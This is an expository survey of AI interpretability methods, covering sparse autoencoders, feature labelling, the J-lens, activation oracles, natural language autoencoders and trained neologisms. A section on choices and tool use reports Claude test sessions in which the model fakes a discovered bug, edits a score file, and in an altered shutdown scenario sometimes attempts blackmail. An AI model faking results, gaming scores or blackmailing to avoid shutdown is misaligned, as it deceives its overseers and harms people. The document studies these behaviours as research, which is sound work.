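An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f of numbers, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number fᵢ by a fixed direction dᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant, to get an approximation x̂. The directions form the *dictionary*, and each entry in it is a *feature*. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make this loss small, as *SAGE* (2025) sets out:

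‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features.

Suppose x is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, with weights 3 and 4, reproduce x exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The third alone, with weight 5, also reproduces x exactly, with a penalty of 0.5. The best weight is 4.95, because lowering the weight from 5 adds an error of 0.05² = 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, which brings the total to 0.4975. The penalty therefore makes features slightly weaker than they should be. Newer designs, called TopK, instead keep a fixed number of the largest features and set the rest to zero.

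Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and how many features can be active at once, and training determines which directions the dictionary contains. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 features for one layer of the language model GPT-2, with 64 active at a time.

### How a language model names a feature

A trained dictionary contains only numbered directions. A person or a language model names each one by examining the inputs where it is most active and noting what they have in common. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), researchers automated this process in 2023, first for single neurons in GPT-2 and later for sparse autoencoders.

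*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a typical procedure. A program runs text through the network and records where a feature is active. A language model reads some of those passages and writes a short label. A language model then uses only the label to judge which of 100 further examples activate the feature. The feature is active in 50 of them, with equal numbers from each tenth of its range of strength, and inactive in the other 50. In *detection* scoring the model judges whole sentences, and in *fuzzing* it judges only highlighted words.

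Naming 540 features this way cost about $50, of which $45 was for scoring. At that price, a dictionary of 131,000 features would cost about $12,000, so a laboratory could afford to check every label.

Paulo and Belrose applied detection scoring to dictionaries of 32,768 features from a small language model, Pythia 160M, using 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the average label scored a little less than halfway between chance and a perfect score.

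A wrong label can also get a high score. Suppose a feature responds only to lions but is labelled "animals". If two of the 50 inactive passages mention other animals, the label still gets 98 of 100 passages right. Randomly chosen passages contain few such near misses, so they rarely show that a label is too broad.

The sparsity penalty itself creates features that are likely to be given such labels. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words that start with L that may not activate on the word "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for "lion". In the example with (3, 4), if (1, 0) stands for "starts with L", (0, 1) for "big cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "lion", the penalty is lowest when only the "lion" feature is used. The label "starts with L" is then right for almost every word but wrong for "lion", which a random sample would probably not include.

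A label can also be too narrow. Suppose a feature responds to all animals but most strongly to lions, and the language model that writes the label is given only the strongest examples. The label "lions" would get a perfect score on a test that also used only strong examples. A broader test might use 50 passages that activate the feature, drawn equally from ten levels of activation strength, and 50 that don't. If lions make up only the top level, the label is right about 5 of the active passages and all 50 inactive ones, so it scores 55 out of 100. But a label that misses a fifth of the active passages still scores 90 on this test.

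In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that labels inferred from examples are superficial. They insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model can describe features it has not seen, including those from separately trained dictionaries. This avoids collecting examples for each feature, but the descriptions still need testing.

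Accurate labels also don't prove that a network has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which dictionaries trained on a language model with random weights still received plausible labels. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this in chess by also probing an untrained network. A dictionary likewise needs to be compared with one built from an untrained network.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of finding directions. The autoencoders had a large advantage in the early layers of a small model. By layer 4 they were only about as good as independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals, and in the final layer they offered little improvement.

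### Does another training run find the same features?

The learned vocabulary may not be the network's only correct one. If it were, training again from a different random starting point should produce it again. But in general, different sets of quantities can explain the same data. Suppose two independent quantities a and b, each following the same bell curve around zero, generate some data. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so the data fit either pair equally well.

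Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019. When independent factors generate the data, infinitely many other sets of factors have exactly the same distribution, with each new factor mixing all the original ones. Without further assumptions about the data or the model, no method can tell from unlabelled data which set is right.

Sparsity is such an assumption. Suppose only one of a and b is ever active at a time. When a is 5 and b is 0, the original pair has a total of 5, while each mixture is about 3.54, for a total of about 7.07. The penalty is therefore lower for the original pair.

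Sparsity doesn't always determine a single dictionary of features. Suppose part of a network's activations represents the direction an agent is facing, as a point on a circle. A dictionary could cover the circle with eight evenly spaced directions, such as north and north-east. If all headings are equally common, rotating all eight by ten degrees produces a dictionary that is just as sparse and accurate. One training run might therefore produce a feature for "north" and the next a feature for "slightly east of north".

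Paulo and Belrose measured how much the learned features depend on the random starting point of training. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting point, and then matched each feature in one dictionary with a similar feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same partner, and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Only 42 per cent of the features from Pythia 160M were shared, and 30 per cent of those from Llama 3 8B, a larger language model with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

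Some of the unshared features had good labels:

| Similarity | Label in the first run (score) | Label of its partner in the second run (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | Characters embedded in a longer word (0.56) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols (0.95) | Percentage symbols (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

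The first row is not typical, because Paulo and Belrose picked it for having a label that was good in one run and poor in the other. Shared features scored higher on average. But the row does show that someone who trained only the second dictionary could lack a usable word.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one dictionary. With nine, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than the newer TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

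Gerasimov and colleagues found better agreement when they trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because the study used a different network, a dictionary half the size, and only the decoder directions.

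The unstable features, which failed to reappear, were mostly minor. Their labels often described surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of labels for stable features. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's prediction of the next word, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Frequency cannot account for this, because stable features were active only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones.

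As a group, the unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activations in each run, but each run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues then built dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs, and these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries.

Choosing features that reappear in every training run is a sensible way to get a more reliable vocabulary, but these features can still be misleading. If the sparsity penalty is lower when the "starts with L" feature stays inactive on "lion", that is true whatever the starting point of the run. Reproducibility also doesn't determine how fine the distinctions should be. People choose the size of the dictionary, and one feature in a small dictionary may become several more specific ones in a large dictionary.

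### Representations that a model can put into words

A language model already has its own vocabulary, the *tokens* (words and pieces of words) it can output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used these tokens to label directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. Their method doesn't need a trained dictionary or a second model to write the labels.

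They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a tiny change to the activations h at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

The model has a fixed matrix W that turns its final activations into a score for each token. The row of WJ for the token "spider" is a direction v, and v·h estimates how strongly the activation h inclines the model to say "spider" now or later. J is averaged over many prompts because an effect in one prompt may be peculiar to that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations they can build from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the *J-space*.

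These directions are defined by their effect on what a model says, so it would be circular to explain the output "spider" by a direction chosen because it leads to that output. Tests involving words that appear in neither the question nor the answer are more informative.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

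Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17 percentage points earlier in the network's depth than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model computes the animal first and uses it to compute the number of legs. It is also evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8".

In another experiment, the researchers found directions without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same unspoken concept. They split each direction into a J-space part, typically 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When they held the J-space amounts for the concept fixed, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to 6 per cent. This is strong evidence that, for questions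 of this kind, the answer depends mainly on the part with words attached.

The swaps worked much less well for some subjects. In a test with several questions about each concept, 42 of 48 swaps between countries gave the right new answer, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

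### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain. The rest includes information that the model uses. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

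Line breaks show the same division. The model can continue a text and start new lines at roughly the right width without any number words appearing in the J-lens. When the model is asked how long a line is, number words do appear in the J-lens, and swapping them changes its answer. "It broke the line after 46 characters" may therefore be a good explanation even if the model broke the line without using the word "46". An observer who relied on the J-lens would miss this reason, and could miss similar reasons for an agent's routine actions.

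Gurnee and colleagues also checked which sparse autoencoder features line up with a few J-lens directions. The share that did, excluding features that merely promote the next word, peaked at about 15 per cent of the dictionary. Features outside the J-space mostly related to syntax and bookkeeping. One responds to the variable in a loop that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation. People can understand the labels for these features, but the J-lens gives unrelated words for them. Automatic labelling can thus name distinctions that the J-lens cannot, although Gurnee and colleagues warn that the dictionary may combine things that should be separate.

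The J-lens is also limited to single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages in which each was the natural next word. They derived each word's direction from the model's average activations at the end of its passages. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) likewise derives directions from candidate phrases and compares them with an activation. Both methods work only if someone or something proposes the right phrase. A concept with no existing name would need a longer description or a coined word.

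### Choices and tool use

Some J-lens experiments concern actions rather than facts. In a simple choice game, the model is given a series of past choices ending in A, told that the last outcome made it happy or sad, and asked to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. The J-lens shows words such as "repeat" when the model was told it was happy and "switch" when told it was sad. Swapping the directions for these words between the two cases reversed the choice in both. The explanation "It chose B because it had decided to switch" is therefore well grounded in this game. However, the prompt had already mentioned both strategies, so words for them were bound to be available.

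Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 include less tidy cases, in which the model uses software tools. In one session, it looks for a bug in a program, fails to find one, and decides to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens shows "panic" where the model changes course and "fake" as it begins to add the bug. In another session, the model has to improve a system's performance but edits the file of scores instead, while "manipulation" appears in the J-lens. These words help to explain what the model is doing before it admits it in its text. But individual sessions cannot show how often "fake" or "manipulation" would also appear in harmless ones.

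In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them its written reasoning stated that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and related words, this figure fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

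The model thus originally avoided blackmail partly because it recognised a test. This was not the main reason, because 93 per cent of the altered runs still contained no blackmail attempt, and the model usually argued that blackmail is wrong. All the runs used variations on six prompts, so the 7 per cent rate is weak evidence of how often the model would attempt blackmail in other situations.

### Models that describe activations in sentences

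Single words don't express how concepts fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Several groups therefore train language models to describe activations in sentences.

An *activation oracle* takes another model's activations and a question about them, and answers in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples. For Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, training took only ten hours on a single high-end chip. An oracle can answer questions its builders didn't anticipate, but it has to learn from examples whose answers researchers already know.

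Activation oracles' answers are hard to trust. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucinations and vagueness among the problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and four changes to the training improved the oracles' abilities only marginally. An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text, so a correct answer could reveal nothing about how the model processed it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that oracles answer in plain sentences that don't indicate how certain the answers are.

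*Natural language autoencoders* can be trained without known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two language models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a sparse autoencoder, but English text replaces the list of features.

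The researchers measure reconstruction quality by the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's error to the error from always predicting the average activation. This share reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions did not capture 20% to 40% of the variance.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary text, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from its starting point. The descriptions still have the style of those summaries. Even here, the wording started from text that people had selected and a language model had summarised.

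The descriptions contain false statements, which the researchers call *confabulations*. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king whom the text never mentions. These false details usually fit the subject, so readers can trust the general theme more than a specific detail. Claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true.

The two models could achieve a good reconstruction by using a private code. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a closely related system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

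Ten arbitrary yes-or-no choices, such as whether to begin with an article, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so they could identify one activation in 1,000 without describing any of them. The image classifier that Jethani and colleagues studied had the same weakness, because the choice of a single pixel revealed the digit. The retrieval rate therefore measures how accurately activations are identified, and the 4.3 per cent of failures should not be read as the share of false statements.

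Other tests are more favourable to the descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely named the subtracted word, which would be unlikely if they were only a code for identifying familiar activations.

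Training can also discourage the false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reward a description for indicating the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single best guess. On three model families, the descriptions were as useful as those from the ordinary method, and confabulation grew more slowly. Gurnee and colleagues instead trained the reconstructor first, to produce the directions that belong to given phrases, and then kept it fixed so that it could not adapt to a code. The resulting phrases explained only 31 per cent of the variance on average, but the researchers suspect that these phrases contain fewer confabulations.

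A person can also test a particular description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The failures don't show that the description was wrong, because the plan may also exist in other layers or at other positions in the text.

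In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

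## New words trained into language models

Automatic labels describe a network's features in existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that such words often mislead, and that people and machines need *neologisms*, newly coined words, to refer to each other's concepts.

The proposal to train new words into language models is based on the premise that machines may have concepts people lack, and that even the concepts the two seem to share will probably differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single activation in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. People who see the name "sentiment" may assume that the activation matches the human concept. A label such as sentiment_M, with M for "machine", would remind them that it probably differs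 in ways nobody has studied yet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that in everyday talk about AI, people use the human mind as a reference point even when the underlying processes differ, and that fluent conversation strengthens this habit.

A new label risks making an empty explanation more persuasive, as naming the disorder did in the experiments on a patient's odd behaviour. For example, "it answered that way because of sentiment_M" could persuade people without explaining anything. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They see a new word as a first step, and expect it to help most with concepts just beyond what people already understand.

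They also think the pressures that keep ordinary words useful would do the same for new ones. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" is too vague to give a listener much information. A good word falls between these extremes, so people can reuse it. It also combines with other words, as "house" does in "courthouse" and "houseboat".

### Four rival views

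One of the four objections that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer is that the gap will close by itself, because larger models already handle human language far better than smaller ones did. They reply that models will probably keep making strange mistakes, such as changing a response completely because of one meaningless word in the prompt, and that machines which outperform people will widen the gap. But outperforming people doesn't necessarily widen it, because a machine can win by applying familiar concepts more accurately or by looking further ahead. Ordinary chess words, for example, were enough to explain AlphaZero's bishop detour. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the gap is growing for each kind of task.

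Another objection is that existing words are enough if one uses many of them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long description may be possible for any concept, so their argument doesn't fully support their title. They defend new words for their brevity. For example, one new predicate replaces the 512 clauses needed to describe a controller that acts when an odd number of ten predicates are true. But a listener could learn that predicate only because somebody could define it in existing words, so the existing vocabulary may be good enough for teaching a concept and still too clumsy for everyday use.

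The other two objections come from work on reverse-engineering networks. The first is that a complete map of a network's features and circuits would explain every decision, and the second is that an explanation should leave out as little detail as possible. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that such mapping can scale to larger models, and point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand it. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers can run a network and change any part of it. Their better argument is that a network's exact calculations are already available, and nobody considers them a sufficient explanation. A map of features would also need labels, so making maps and coining words are less opposed than they appear in the debate.

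### Adding one word to a frozen model

A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *Neologism learning* adds a token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

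One of the new words researchers trained into Gemma is "~singlesentence", which is used to request a one-sentence answer. A stronger language model wrote three one-sentence answers to each of 700 general questions. The researchers used these as the preferred responses and Gemma's ordinary answers, which average 42.9 sentences, as the rejected ones. They added "Give me a ~singlesentence answer" to each question. The spelling is only for the researchers' benefit, since Gemma receives the word as a single embedding, which started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate".

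Training changes that embedding to make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Let C be the change in the log-probability of the preferred response compared with the original model, and R the same change for the rejected response. The loss to minimise is

−log σ(β(C − R)) − log σ(βC),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. (Both papers print a plus sign where the comparison with the original model requires a minus, probably by mistake.)

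The second term keeps training from reducing the loss by making both responses less likely. With β at 0.2, each term starts at 0.69, because C and R are both 0. Suppose training lowers C to −10 and R to −20. The first term falls to 0.13, even though the model is now less likely to give either response. But the second term rises to 2.13, which raises the total from 1.39 to 2.25, so training reverses the change. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim adopted this loss after early versions lowered both probabilities and produced broken text.

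On 100 new questions, the trained word cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 1.9. The preferred answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed 98 per cent of the gap.

If a user leaves the new word out, the model behaves as before, because nothing else in it has changed. This is convenient for control, but it limits what the word can explain, because the original model never used it in any decision. If a word is trained to produce one-sentence answers, for example, success shows only that some input makes the network answer that way, not that the network already distinguished one-sentence answers from others.

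### Asking the model what its word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the new words meant, a method they call *self-verbalisation*. They asked for synonyms and also asked 12 longer questions, for instance about what such answers are like. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies to the 12 questions into one instruction.

A model can easily produce a false meaning for a new word, so they checked the results with *plug-in evaluation*, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the instruction and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed for the seven words they trained.

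| Target behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short answer | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong answer | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

The new words work well, except the one for long answers. The figures for synonyms depend heavily on one success, "statement" for single-sentence answers, and the other six average only 15 per cent. Overshooting the target counts as a success and scores above 100, which also raises the averages. With every score capped at 100, the new words average 90 per cent and the long descriptions 78.

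The description with the highest score in the table, for "wrong answer", is a poor one. The training examples were factually wrong or badly flawed, but the description is an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters and avoid complete sentences. The language model judge rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the training examples. The plug-in test shows that a description moves one score in the right direction, but a different instruction may move it just as far. Measuring a second property, such as coherence, would have distinguished these answers from the training examples.

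The new token for frequent use of "like" shows the opposite failure. "Like" makes up 9.0 per cent of all words in the preferred answers, 9.3 per cent in answers produced with the token, and only 3.1 per cent in those produced with its description. The description mentions "like" as a filler but begins by asking for a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone". The synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone".

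These words probably come from the embeddings' starting values. The embedding for this token began as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma seems to have described what remained of that word's meaning. The token for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) later reported the same effect in image models, where a model asked directly about learned tokens usually describes the token they started from, a blank space.

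The echo does not always occur. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on a different model, Mistral 7B, and started both of their words from "general". For a word trained to produce child-friendly answers, Mistral gave the synonyms "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple", none of which means "general". Training each word from several unrelated starting points and keeping only the synonyms that recur would be an easy way to remove the echo.

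### Self-knowledge or observed behaviour?

Self-verbalisation is surprising when it works, because the training data contain examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it. When asked what single-sentence answers are, Gemma correctly replied that they are complete, self-contained and exactly one sentence long.

The case of flattery is less clear. Asked what flattery answers are, Gemma called them "almost robotic" and overly formal, and in two other replies clever and playful. None of this describes flattery, but in some of these replies Gemma also praised the questioner's brilliance. Gemini read all the replies and wrote an instruction to open with a warm compliment on the user's intelligence, which closed 100 per cent of the gap. Anyone could have written that instruction from the praise alone. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar for the "like" token, since Gemma's replies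 about it are full of the word. To that extent, the long descriptions resemble SySLLM's summaries, which describe an agent from the outside.

The image study separated these two sources of information. Its best written prompt was produced by having the model describe objects while the learned tokens were active, then summarising the descriptions. The prompt scored 12.5 on a measure of object detection, of which describing and summarising accounted for 12.2 and the learned tokens for 0.3. A similar comparison for Gemma would give Gemini only the replies to direct questions about meaning, with any flattery or stray "likes" removed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines the same doubt about methods that put activations into words, and tests how much their output depends on how the request is phrased.

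Descriptions of trained embeddings work less well when more has been learned. A *soft prompt* is a sequence of trained embeddings placed in the input. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a language model to translate soft prompts of 20 embeddings into English. When used as prompts, the translations kept an average of 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance, though they were often recognisably about the right task. The translation of a soft prompt for classifying musical instruments listed all five correct instruments but also added the harp, the cello and the banjo.

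The most discouraging result concerns skills learned by reinforcement learning, which is also how many agents learn their policies. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used soft prompts of 256 embeddings to transfer such skills from trained models to their untrained versions. For one model trained for mathematics, the soft prompt closed 86.8 per cent of the gap between the two versions' output probabilities, mainly by making the untrained model check its intermediate results. Written instructions meant to have the same effect closed at most 2.1 per cent.

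This does not contradict the results for Gemma, because a sequence of 256 embeddings can hold far more than a single word, and matching output probabilities is harder than matching a sentence count. But "it checks its intermediate results" is the kind of explanation a person would want, and it appears to be true. It works as a summary, yet fails the plug-in test almost completely. A low plug-in score can therefore mean that a description is false, that it is incomplete, or that the model cannot carry it out on request.

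Researchers are still trying other ways to find out what learned embeddings contain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studies traits that a model picks up from seemingly unrelated data. Its method puts a soft prompt where a model's standing instructions normally go and asks the model to repeat those instructions word for word.

### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal test, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Its response wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed synonyms such as "no", "absence" and "lack". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to a single sentence.

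The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the trained token. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they consistently change a model's behaviour, but people see them as unrelated.

The template alone can't explain the result, because "record", another of the suggested synonyms, left Gemma's answers at 42.8 sentences. The claim that only machines understand "lack" this way is less secure, because it rests on the authors' own sense of the word. Some people might well take a "lack answer" to be one with most of the content missing. Google makes both models, so the agreement between them may also reflect shared training methods or data.

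Either way, the result shows that a readable label can have the right effect on the model while giving people the wrong idea. Someone who read "the model gave a lack answer" would probably expect an evasive or deficient reply, not a short recipe for tiramisu. In the same experiments, asking for a "tiny" answer made Gemma's replies somewhat more wrong, and asking for an "unrivaled" one made them somewhat more flattering, though each word closed only about a quarter of the gap.

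A label can also make sense to people without having the expected effect on the model. Gemma's list of synonyms for the word that lengthens answers began with "detailed", but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's replies slightly shorter, at 733 words instead of 778. Someone who judged the two labels only by reading them would have kept "detailed" and rejected "lack".

Plug-in evaluation tests a label only on the model. Testing whether the label explains anything to people would require showing it to them and seeing whether they can predict what the model will do, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues did with explanations in the rescue game. None of the studies of learned words includes such a test. Automatic labels for features have the same problem, because the language model that scores a label may share the labeller's unusual understanding of a word.

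### Putting new words together

New words combine only partly with each other and with ordinary language, although their ability to combine is part of the case for using them. Hewitt and colleagues first trained each word in a single sentence pattern, "Give me a ~concept answer". Prompts that asked for two concepts at once then scored 52 per cent on average. Training with 16 patterns, including negative ones such as "not ~concept", raised this to 76 per cent, but it also used about ten times as many steps.

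Park and colleagues found a sharper drop when they used two of their words in one prompt. Their child-friendly word closed 69.2 per cent of the gap by itself, but 23.4 per cent when used with their word for short answers, which closed 95.5 per cent by itself.

Combining learned words may be a separate skill that needs its own training. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained tokens for 15 simple requirements, such as answering in Spanish or staying under 50 words. They then trained a further token to link pairs of them, and tested it on sets of three that included requirements it had not been trained on. The model satisfied all three requirements 33.2 per cent of the time when the tokens were only listed, 47.1 per cent with the ordinary English "and" between them, and 59.5 per cent with the trained linking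 token. Plain English instructions gave 54.0 per cent, and instructions and tokens together gave 62.9 per cent, so the new words can be used alongside ordinary language.

### Who chose the concepts?

In nearly all of this work, people chose the distinctions that the new words name. For the seven words in the table, Hewitt and colleagues produced the training answers by giving a language model plain English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible," so the concepts already had good names before training. The experiments use these known meanings to check whether a model can learn a word and say what it means, but they don't test whether the method can find a distinction that nobody has thought of.

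A new word also offers little advantage where an English phrase already exists. In the replication on Mistral, a plain instruction closed 94.8 per cent of the gap for short answers, almost the same as the new word. For child-friendly answers, the instruction closed 85.7 per cent and the new word 69.2. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a token on 20 written definitions of "hallucinations" and used it in an instruction telling a model not to hallucinate. The share of hallucinated answers fell from 28.7 to 21.9 per cent. With the ordinary word in the same instruction, it fell to 19.1.

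Creating words for machine-to-human communication is harder, because each word should stand for something the machine distinguishes and people don't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this with a word for what a small Gemma model rates as a good answer. The model wrote seven answers to each of 50 questions and scored them from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer was used as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The researchers then asked for answers that were "extremely good_M" or "extremely not good_M" and had the model score 50 of each, which averaged 3.8 and 3.2 respectively.

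If the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference would be 0.2, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.6. But the paper gives no scores for responses to a plain English request for a "good" or "bad" answer, so readers can't tell whether good_M differs from "good". The machine concept also started from the human word, because the model assigned its scores in reply to an English prompt that asked how good each response was.

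The word "good_M" also doesn't explain anything by itself. "It gave this answer because the answer is good_M" means only that the model would score the answer highly, which is as circular as explaining a left turn by a "leftish" state. To get checkable claims in ordinary English, the researchers had to read the answers. They found that a tiramisu recipe written for "extremely good_M" was effusive and richly worded, that "extremely not good_M" produced a refusal to give any recipe, and that refusals often received the model's lowest scores.

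Hewitt and colleagues later tried a concept further from human experience, which no person can judge by reading. Their word "likely" is meant to make Gemma give a response to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The trained word succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a prompt containing five examples.

Much of the success of "likely" seems to come from shortness. Asking only for a "short" answer, using a word trained alongside "likely", produced likely responses 72 per cent of the time, more than asking for likely ones did. Asking for answers with many numbers produced likely responses 10 per cent of the time. Adding "likely" raised this to 24 per cent, while the share of short responses stayed at about 4 or 5 per cent, so the word had evidently also picked up something other than shortness that makes a response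 probable to Gemini. The paper does not identify this other property, because its descriptions and synonyms cover only the seven concepts that people had named in advance.
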